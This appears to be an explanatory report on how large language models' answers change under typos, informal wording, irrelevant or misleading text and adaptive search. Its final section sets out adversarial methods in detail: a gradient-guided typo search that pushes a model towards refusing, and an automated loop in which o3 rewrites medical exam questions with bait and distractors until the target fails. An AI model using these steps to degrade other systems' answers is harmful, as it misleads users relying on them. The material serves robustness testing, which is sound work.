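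### How much of the variation comes from wording

The split of the variance that Romanou and colleagues use follows from the fact that every answer scores 1 or 0.

Let p be the share of wordings in which the model answers a particular item correctly, and let m be the average of p over all items, which is the overall accuracy. Squaring a 1 or a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the variance of all the scores is m − m². Adding and subtracting the average of p² gives two parts:

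m − m² = (average of p² − m²) + (m − average of p²)

The first part is the variance of p between items. The second is the average over items of p(1 − p), the variance across the wordings of one item.

In a hypothetical test, a model is given ten items, each in five wordings. It answers six items correctly in all five wordings, two in none, and the other two in three of the five.

| Number of items | p | p² | p(1 − p) |
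|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average over all ten | 0.72 | 0.672 | 0.048 |

The total variance is 0.72 − 0.72², or 0.2016. The variance between items is 0.672 − 0.72², or 0.1536, which leaves 0.048 within items. Wording therefore accounts for 0.048/0.2016, or 24%, of the total variance. In the actual experiments, it accounted for about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

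The share of variance due to wording can rise without the model becoming more brittle. Suppose a new version solves the two items that the old one always failed, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises from 72% to 92%, and total variance falls to 0.0736. The variance due to wording is still 0.048, but it now makes up 65% of the total. The share rises as a test saturates because the model consistently fails fewer items.

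Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to saturation. For GPQA, whose questions are graduate-level science, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. If each question had many wordings, a model that picked one of four options at random each time would answer about a quarter of the wordings of every question correctly. Nearly all the variance would then be between wordings of the same question, even though the test was far too hard for the model.

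With only one run per wording, the share includes the randomness of text generation. In the example, the two unstable items might have a 60% chance of a correct answer in any wording. The calculation would still attribute 0.048 to wording, so that figure is an upper bound on the variance that these wordings cause. Running each wording several times would show how much of it is due to chance. The share also depends on which changes the tester includes. A set of only mild paraphrases would give a smaller share than one full of heavy typos.

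### Realistic typing errors

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a 4-letter one. It then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands, and it leaves numbers unchanged.

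English-speaking judges rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 sentences whose typos ignored the keyboard layout. In Arabic, MulTypo sentences did no better than sentences with random typos.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. With one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of the score it got without typos, and the largest lost 3.7%. Size made no consistent difference in the Qwen family, where the small and large models both lost 5.7% and the medium one lost 8.2%. The effect also depended on the task. At the same typo rate, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed when they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on a reading-comprehension test.

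The table gives average scores on clean text and with one typo per ten words.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 | 62.3 → 58.8 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 | 52.9 → 50.8 | 40.9 → 38.3 |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 52.4 | 41.9 → 35.3 |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 20.3 → 19.1 |

The losses in English and German are small, and Gemma improved slightly in English. Russian and Bengali speakers would fare worse with most of these models. But the languages were not all tested on the same tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

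How typos are generated can matter as much as how many there are. On mathematical word problems with four typos per ten words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 42.7 with MulTypo errors, 36.2 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and 26.0 with random ones. Random typos therefore exaggerate the loss. MulTypo may understate it, since at the highest typo rate its errors lowered scores less than the Wikipedia ones on all five tasks. The Wikipedia collection includes some word substitutions, which are not typing errors.

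A single typing slip can do more damage in Japanese than in English. People usually type Japanese words by sound in Latin letters, and software converts them into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the software may produce a meaningless string with a stray "k" at the end. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) introduced five kinds of input error into 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

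| Input error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | "sanka" typed as "sanak" | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | "tango" (word) typed as "hango" | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "genzai" (now) converted to "original sin" | 60.5% |
| Japanese mode left on for Latin text | "tanh" converted to "た n h" | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | "AI" converted to "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

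All 11 models lost accuracy when the text contained typos made by pressing a wrong key or pressing keys in the wrong order. On a test of everyday knowledge, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped keys and 73.0% with wrong keys, perhaps because short questions contain fewer clues to the misspelled word.

The last two rows of the table suggest that unusual tokens alone don't explain the loss of accuracy. Wide letters and leftover Japanese mode also turn familiar strings into unusual ones, yet they barely reduce accuracy. The effect of an error seems to depend on whether the model can recover the word from its sound or from the rest of the sentence. This conclusion is tentative because the homophones came from a fixed list and the last two errors affect only Latin letters and digits, so they may have altered less of each question. Mibayashi and Ohshima leave the role of tokenization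 to future work.

### Reasoning and heavily misspelled text

In many tests, researchers switch off or limit a model's reasoning to save money, as Romanou and colleagues did with GPT-5. They note that GPT-5's scores are therefore a lower bound on what it can achieve. A model that reasons step by step could work out what a garbled question means before answering it.

They tested this idea with Claude Opus 4.5 and three damaging changes: typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The proportional effect on errors barely changed at all:

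| Prompt | Errors on clean items | Errors on altered items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.00% | 10.79% | 35% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.98% | 9.36% | 34% |

Reasoning made Opus more accurate on both kinds of item but not noticeably less sensitive to the changes. This result comes from one model that was prompted to reason, so it may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

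The losses in this comparison are also much smaller than in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Opus's score by an average of 5.1 points. Two differences in method could explain the gap. The reasoning comparison pools all the questions, so large tests such as MMLU count for more, and it leaves out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. If leaving out those questions explains much of the gap, part of the loss in the main results comes from unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

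Models can also cope with text that most people would find tiring to read. Opus lost 4.3 points when about half the words contained typos. With seven typos per ten words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that Zhao and colleagues tested still scored 61.9 on a four-option reading test, where guessing would give 25. It scored 38.8 on word problems. A few random typos in an English question are therefore unlikely to change a strong model's answer, though an attacker who tries many typos and keeps the most harmful ones can cause more errors.

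GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable models in these experiments, both date from 2025. Their successors may lose less accuracy, but greater capability has not removed the problem so far. Opus 4.5 was much more accurate than Llama 3.3-70B on unaltered inputs, yet the two models' largest losses from word-level changes differed by only one point.

### Typos and informal style in messages from patients

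A benchmark item has one accepted answer, but a model may give people different medical advice depending on how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to synthetic cancer-patient messages and to health questions from Reddit. The changes included typos, all-lowercase text, uncertain phrasing ("maybe", "I think") and colourful language ("oh god", "really"). For typos, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days".

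Four models, including GPT-4 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, gave advice on each message. Llama-3-8B then extracted whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. Because the models' answers vary even when the message stays the same, Gourabathina and colleagues also sampled new answers to the unchanged messages and subtracted the rate at which those differed. The table shows the remaining difference, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

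| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it towards less care, as lowercase text and colourful language did. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* omits this distinction and describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine changes to the text. Most of the paper's figures of about that size count shifts in advice in both directions. The increases in shifts towards home care range from 1.0 to 6.5 points.

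On the messages for which clinicians' answers were available, colourful language increased wrong advice to stay at home by 5.9 points compared with resampling, and typos increased it by 1.8. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other answers improved. Accuracy alone would not have shown the increase in the errors that matter most here, since staying at home with a serious illness is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment.

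In a separate test with 1,333 written cases, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.0 points. They lowered it by 6.5 points when a simulated patient answered the model's questions over several turns. The other changes had similar effects, and even replacing full stops with exclamation marks lowered accuracy on the written cases by 5.2 points. These losses are large, but GPT-4 and the Llama 3 models are several generations old.

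A change of tone might also give a doctor useful information, since frightened language could be a reason to see someone sooner. To address this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, showed clean and rewritten cases to ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. They tested changes of gender and tone but not typos. On the clean cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful.

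They then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. Averaged over the four changes, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, and the medical model MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3. This is good evidence that the models reacted to wording that did not change the physicians' decision. These results can't fairly compare models with physicians, because the selection removed the cases in which the physicians' majority had changed.

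The errors went in a different direction from those in the earlier study. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and often more so after the rewriting. A hospital therefore can't correct for informal language by assuming that it always makes a model too cautious or always makes it not cautious enough. It would have to test the particular model on messages from its own patients, including those who write in a hurry or in a second language.

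## Experiments that add irrelevant or misleading text

The text around a question can change while the question stays the same. People paste long emails into prompts, and software that lets a model work on a computer adds logs, web pages and records of earlier steps. Most of this text is irrelevant to the question, and some may suggest a wrong answer.

### Invented words before a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured the effect of meaningless text. They made a list of 10,000 strings of random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", leaving out any that were too common in English. From this list they built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before benchmark questions. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult questions) and SimpleQA Verified (which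 asks for short facts), and 190 from GPQA Diamond.

Eight models answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each context. The share of correct answers in each condition estimates the model's chance of getting that question right. Six models ran without reasoning and the other two at their lowest reasoning setting.

Average accuracy changed little for the strongest models, by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 on any of the four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising on some and falling on others.

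Zhang and colleagues describe these changes with two measures. Instability is the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of the questions that lost the most. Unlike the share of variance due to wording, both compare the altered prompts with the clean one. An invented test of ten questions shows how they work:

| Question | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with added text | Change |
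|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | +40 |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 5 to 10 | 100% each | 100% each | 0 |

Average accuracy is 84% in both conditions. The sizes of the changes add up to 140 points across ten questions, so instability is 14 points. The worst tenth of ten questions is one question, so worst-tail degradation is the 60 points lost on question 1.

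The next table gives results for GPQA Diamond. All columns except the first are in percentage points, and the last two are corrected for chance.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
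| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

This table includes the study's highest instability, 13.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its highest worst-tail degradation, 53.2 for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.5's values on the other benchmarks were no higher than those shown here.

The meaningless text mostly helped Gemini. Instability is the sum of the average gain and the average loss, while the change in average accuracy is the difference between them. Before the correction, Gemini's instability was 16.4 points and its accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so the gains came to about 12.5 points and the losses to about 4. That rise would have been visible from average accuracy alone. Mistral's result is more worrying because its average fell by only 3 points, but its chance of a correct answer fell by more than half on its 19 worst questions.

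### Separating real change from chance

Asking each question once with and once without the added text, then counting the flips, can be badly misleading because answers can also flip between runs of the same prompt. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of the same prompt will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the questions. If its chance is 50%, they will disagree on half.

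Collecting more answers per question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 20 answers in each condition and a 50% chance of success throughout, the two scores for a question will still differ by 12.5 points on average. Random differences in opposite directions would cancel in average accuracy, but they add up in a measure that ignores direction. Chance also distorts worst-tail degradation, because the tenth of questions with the largest losses will include many whose scores fell only by chance.

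Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from the clean answers alone. For each question, they drew random samples from the 20 clean answers and treated some as clean and others as altered. They then calculated both measures. Any change they found was due to chance, since all the samples came from the same answers. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average, called the noise floor, from the observed value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for about half of both the observed instability (2.2 of 4.6 points) and the observed worst-tail degradation (10.6 of 20.6 points).

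The correction is rough and can subtract too much. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a corrected instability of 1.2 points and an average loss of 2.1, but the average size of the changes can't be smaller than the change in the average. Random variation adds its full amount only on questions where the text has no real effect. On a question with a large real change, it makes the measured change larger about as often as smaller, so there is little to subtract.

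As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half the answers to pick the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss. On GPQA, GPT-5.5 lost 15.6 points (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4) and Mistral Large 3 lost 61.7 (95% interval 40.0 to 74.8). The exact losses are uncertain, partly because a tenth of GPQA is so few questions, but Mistral Large 3 clearly lost much more than GPT-5.5.

### Which questions change

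The affected questions were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, where the worst tenth is 50 questions, two models shared about 8 of them on average, compared with 5 expected by chance. The changes had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models.

Noise could also produce a low correlation, so Zhang and colleagues compared two halves of the same model's answers. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations between halves ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of fragile questions, and a list made with one model is nearly useless for testing another. Reading the questions doesn't help much to find the fragile ones either. Three language models flagged ambiguous questions, but ambiguity was unrelated to the changes. Questions a model answered correctly only some of the time tended to change more, but this didn't predict whether the change would be an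 improvement.

GPT-5.5 labelled 62% of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro as calculation mistakes. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9, and both replies that Zhang and colleagues print begin with the wrong answer, 19. The model then calculated 20 and changed its choice in the reply to the version without the invented words, but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 in the other. The prompt asked for an answer and a brief explanation, which probably encouraged the model to answer before calculating.

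Reasoning before answering helps with errors of this kind. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where worst-tail degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall. A low reasoning setting removed most of GPT-5.4's disadvantage relative to GPT-5.5, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. Step-by-step prompting barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's relative sensitivity to typos, so the benefit of such prompting seems to depend on the kind of disturbance.

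Adding even ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with the length of the added text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so a test with short additions can't identify the questions that will fail in a long prompt.

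Real prompts rarely contain 10,000 tokens of invented words, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random real tokens, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. All three caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. The conversation is also the most realistic of the four kinds of added text, since people often ask a chatbot several unrelated questions in a row.

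Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less stable. In an MMLU version of the test with 1,000 tokens of added text, the base version of Google's Gemma-4-12B had an accuracy of 58.5% and a worst-tail degradation of 24.5 points. The version trained to follow instructions had an accuracy of 78.5% and a degradation of 40.7 points. Part of the increase in degradation may reflect the higher accuracy, since a model that answers more questions correctly has more accuracy to lose.

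### Irrelevant details in a word problem

A sentence that seems to belong to the problem is harder to recognise as irrelevant than an invented word. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made this kind of test widely known with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then added statements that had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

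Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for the early reasoning model o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small model Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning. Including solved examples with irrelevant statements in the prompt did not help either of the two models for which they report this test.

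Some added statements were not clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question makes it a condition. The experiment also had no control for the extra length or the extra number.

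Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, supplied these controls. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the problems with irrelevant statements, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three new statements for each template and picked one that was plausible but did not affect the answer. They also wrote neutral sentences of the same length, with and without the same numbers. The table shows how many percentage points each addition lowered the accuracy of three models that reasoned step by step.

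| Added sentence | Llama 3.3-70B | Gemma 2-9B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with the same numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Plausible but irrelevant | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra length alone had almost no effect on average accuracy. Adding an unused number lowered it somewhat, and adding a statement that suggested an operation lowered it much more. The original finding therefore holds for these models, but the size of the effect depends on the experimental setup. Gemma 2-9B lost 57 points in the original experiment and 30 in the new one, which used different statements and no solved examples.

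Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the error inside Llama 3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 layers. For problems that the model solved with the neutral sentence but failed with the distracting one, they copied the model's internal numbers from the neutral run into the distracting run. Copying at one of the first 22 layers fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 the effect had fallen to a tenth of that. Other experiments suggested that the model selects the arithmetic operations between layers 22 and 36. The irrelevant statement therefore seems to make the model choose the wrong operations rather than miscalculate.

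They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that had been counteracting the wrong plan. This corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of randomly chosen heads in other layers corrected 19%, so a fair number of the failures were probably so marginal that almost any disturbance could have reversed them.

These results count against the view that the models have no orderly procedure for solving word problems. They don't refute Mirzadeh and colleagues completely, because a model could still choose its operations by matching the problem to similar ones in its training data. All three models date from 2024, so the losses may be smaller in current ones. Extended reasoning helps but doesn't always prevent the losses. In *DAGGER* (2026), a test with Bengali word problems, reasoning models still scored 14 to 20 points lower when distracting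 statements were added, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models.

### Wrong answers attributed to a source

Some added text is false and bears directly on the answer. A student might tell a chatbot what a classmate chose, or a user might paste in another chatbot's reply. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For every question, they named a randomly chosen wrong option in a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option B." Each question had 11 forms, including a clean version, one with a neutral sentence and several with other claims, which made 220,000 answers in all.

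Their main measure is how often the model switched to the wrong option named in the prompt, among questions it answered correctly in the clean version. This is an induced failure rate with a single attempt. The rate was 41.1% when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert and 12.5% when it attributed the same answer to "most people who saw this question". The table gives the rate for each model.

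| Claimed source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| A student, who "guessed" | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 34.7% |
| Most people | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| A source that is correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 27.3% |
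| A source that is correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 9.6% | 58.6% | 25.9% |

It isn't obvious that a model should ignore the expert. The models answered only about half the questions correctly on their own, and an expert's opinion is evidence. When the prompt named the right option as the expert's choice, accuracy was 84.9%. It was 30.0% when the prompt named a wrong one, and 49.9% with a neutral sentence. If an expert is right a fraction e of the time, accuracy with the expert's answer in the prompt is roughly

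84.9% × e + 30.0% × (1 − e)

This exceeds 49.9% when e is above 0.36. Real experts make more tempting mistakes than a randomly chosen wrong option, which would raise the threshold, but deference would still help in many ordinary settings. Deference becomes a weakness when someone can deliberately put a false claim in the prompt. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend in either setting, since it followed a source described as right 20% of the time as often as one described as right 90% of the time.

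Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often a model would switch to the named option by chance, although they could have calculated this from the answers to the neutral sentence. If a model changed its answer at random on 18% of the questions and spread the changes evenly over nine wrong options, it would choose the named option 2% of the time. The rates for the expert are far above this, but Claude's 1.3% for another AI assistant could be chance.

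The models also had to answer with a single letter and no extended reasoning, so they couldn't question the claim or ask for the expert's reasons. When one of the first four sources gave a wrong answer, Claude gave no valid answer in 11% of cases, which the rates exclude. Each source appeared in only one wording, so the student may have had less influence because of the verb "guessed". The comparison between the expert and the majority is more reliable because both "chose" their answers.

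The model was also much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the other three models had failed the question. In English, the switching rate over the first four sources was 28% on these hard questions and 7% on questions that all three other models answered correctly. Some of the original correct answers to hard questions must have been lucky guesses, and switching away from a guess does not mean the model gave up something it knew.

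### When an average is enough

A company that uses a model to sort 100,000 customer messages mostly cares about the total number of mistakes. If the model gets 90% right with or without old emails in the prompt, staff will have about 10,000 messages to correct either way, even if the model gets different ones wrong. Average accuracy is then a good basis for choosing a model, provided the company measures it on prompts with realistic irrelevant text and all mistakes are about equally serious.

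Item-level changes matter more when a particular answer has to be right. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% on clean prompts and 79.1% with the invented words, while GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% and 80.5%. These averages are close, but GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation was 26.2 points, compared with 10.0 for GPT-5.5. Someone who has tested a few important questions on clean prompts and expects the same answers on cluttered ones would be safer with GPT-5.5. A model update can also flip answers that users have already checked and rely on.

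The difference can be large in a chain of steps where one mistake ruins the result. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, independently of the others. It will finish the task 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If added text raises its chance to 99% on nine steps and lowers it to 9% on the tenth, the average is still 90%, but the model finishes only 0.99⁹ × 0.09, or about 8%, of the time. When all steps start out equally reliable, any uneven change that leaves the average the same lowers the chance of finishing.

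Zhang and colleagues suggest that instability could build up in this way over long tasks, but they tested only separate questions and left measuring this to future work. Real tasks also differ from the example because a model may notice a mistake and redo a step, or carry an early error into every later step. A developer would have to run the whole task many times, with and without the extra text, to find out which effect is larger.

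## Adaptive search for questions a model gets wrong

Random typos test how a model handles mistakes a user might make. In a search, a tester tries many changes and keeps the most damaging one. The failure rate then depends on how many changes the tester tries and how much each result helps in choosing the next.

### Searching for damaging typos

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a search program called the Adversarial Typo Attack. It makes four kinds of typo: a letter from a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. To compare typos, the program needs a measure that changes even when the model's answer stays the same. It uses this loss:

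loss = −log P("Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question.")

Here P is the probability that the model replies to the misspelled question with that sentence. If a typo raises P from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so a lower loss means that the model is closer to giving up. The program repeats four steps:

1. For each word, it calculates the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly a small change in the numbers representing that word would affect the loss. It keeps the words with the largest gradients.
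2. It picks one of these words at random, then a letter in the word and a typo. It does this many times to produce a batch of questions with one new typo each.
3. It calculates the loss for every question in the batch.
4. It keeps the question with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

In an invented round with the pencil item, "sels" might give a loss of 6.2, "buyys" 5.9 and "pen cils" 5.1. The program would keep "pen cils" and look for a second typo to add.

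The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems. The program searched for typos by testing them directly on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, while GPT-4 received the typos found with Mistral.

| Typos per question | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 39.9% | 88% |
| 1 | 38.6% | 38.7% | 87% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 36.8% | 86% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 29.8% | 84% |
| 8 | 19.2% | 23.1% | 81% |

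Four random typos lowered Mistral's score only to 39.2% and left Gemma's about the same, at 40.3%. Four typos found by search therefore lowered Mistral's accuracy by almost four times as much as four random ones. The search also had to test many more than four typos, because each one it kept was the best of a whole batch.

The program picks typos by the model's loss, without checking whether its answer is wrong. Gan and colleagues then scored all the questions, including those the model had failed without typos. Lucky and unlucky answers therefore affect the scores before and after the search in the same way, so the two averages, 43.7% before and 19.2% after, can be fairly compared.

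The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret because Gan and colleagues tested only 100 questions per benchmark and used typos chosen for their effect on Mistral. Those typos had little effect on GPT-4, and the paper concludes that typos hardly matter to a model with human-like comprehension. A search using GPT-4's own replies might have found more harmful ones. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that adding meaningless text makes different models fail on mostly different questions, and the same may be true of typos.

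Some of the edits do more than misspell a word. In a question about beef jerky, the program changed "jerky" to "jer kg", which adds a stray unit of weight to an arithmetic problem. Gan and colleagues call the typos imperceptible because the edited questions share most of their tokens with the originals and GPT-4 still answers most of them. Both reasons are only indirect evidence of what human readers would notice.

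### Rewriting exam questions until the model fails

Calculating gradients requires access to the numbers inside a model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. A tester can still ask a closed model a question, read the answer and try again. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, automated this for medical questions with a system called DAS, for Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic. They revised the preprint in March 2026 and published the study in *Nature Health* that July as *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*.

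The study's main robustness test starts from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It covered 16 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Median accuracy was 86% on the original questions and fell to 80% when one instruction changed from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". Four models still scored above 90%, while Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 dropped by more than 35%.

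Pan and colleagues then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and used o3 to rewrite them until the model failed. The rewriting program had six tools. The last column gives the researchers' rating of how likely each tool's type of change is in clinical use.

| Tool | Change to the question | Accepted answer | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the correct option | The new statement | Low |
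| Question inversion | The question asks which options are not the best | All the other options | Low |
| Choice expansion | The number of options grows from four or five to eight or nine | Unchanged | Low |
| Narrative distraction | An irrelevant sentence, for example about a relative or a pet | Unchanged | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Sentences that favour a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues chose it | Unchanged | High |
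| Physiological impossibility | One measurement becomes impossible, and a new option says that the text contains false information | The new option | High |

In each round, the program used the record of earlier attempts to choose its tools, then rewrote the original question. It could use only one or two tools in each of the first three rounds but could combine more in the last two. The search stopped at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

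In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 had correctly answered that a man could catch gonorrhoea twice because the bacteria change their surface proteins. It still answered correctly after the program applied answer negation, narrative distraction, choice expansion, and negation and expansion together. In the fifth round, the program added a sentence about a puppy's vaccinations and asked which options were *not* the best explanation. The accepted answer was the four options other than the protein changes. Claude named three of them but left out "Lack of necessary vaccination", so the question counted as a failure.

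The median failure rate across the models was 94%. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 77%. Pan and colleagues list differences between models that imply failure rates of 77% for o3, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 100% for three open models. The rate over all 1,600 questions comes to about 91%.

Two board-certified physicians reviewed 100 rewritten questions from each of three tools to check whether they still made sense. They found that 96% of the inverted questions, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options were valid. Invalid questions therefore can't explain most of the failures. Question inversion, the most effective tool, had an average failure rate of 60%, and only about 4 of those percentage points could come from invalid questions.

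Choice expansion is more doubtful. In one published example, a woman became pregnant while taking contraceptive pills and the tuberculosis drug rifampin. The accepted answer is that rifampin makes one liver enzyme break down the hormones faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose this answer and also a newly added option describing another way rifampin speeds up hormone removal. The prompt stated that more than one option could be correct, so this is hard to call a clear medical error.

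### How the attempt limit affects the result

If each attempt has the same chance p of making the model fail, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of producing a wrong answer, the model answers all five attempts correctly about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the tester finds at least one error about 83% of the time.

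| Chance of failure per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 43% | 43% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A constant 43% chance of failure per attempt would produce a 94% failure rate after five attempts. For o4-mini's 69% failure rate, the chance per attempt would be 21%.

The same model can score very high or very low depending on how a study combines its repeated answers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, distinguishes pass@k, the share of cases that a model gets right at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the share that it gets right every time. A model with a 30% chance of failing each attempt would have a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 16.8%. An induced failure rate is one minus a score like pass^k, but calculated from altered versions of each question instead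 of repeated attempts at the same one.

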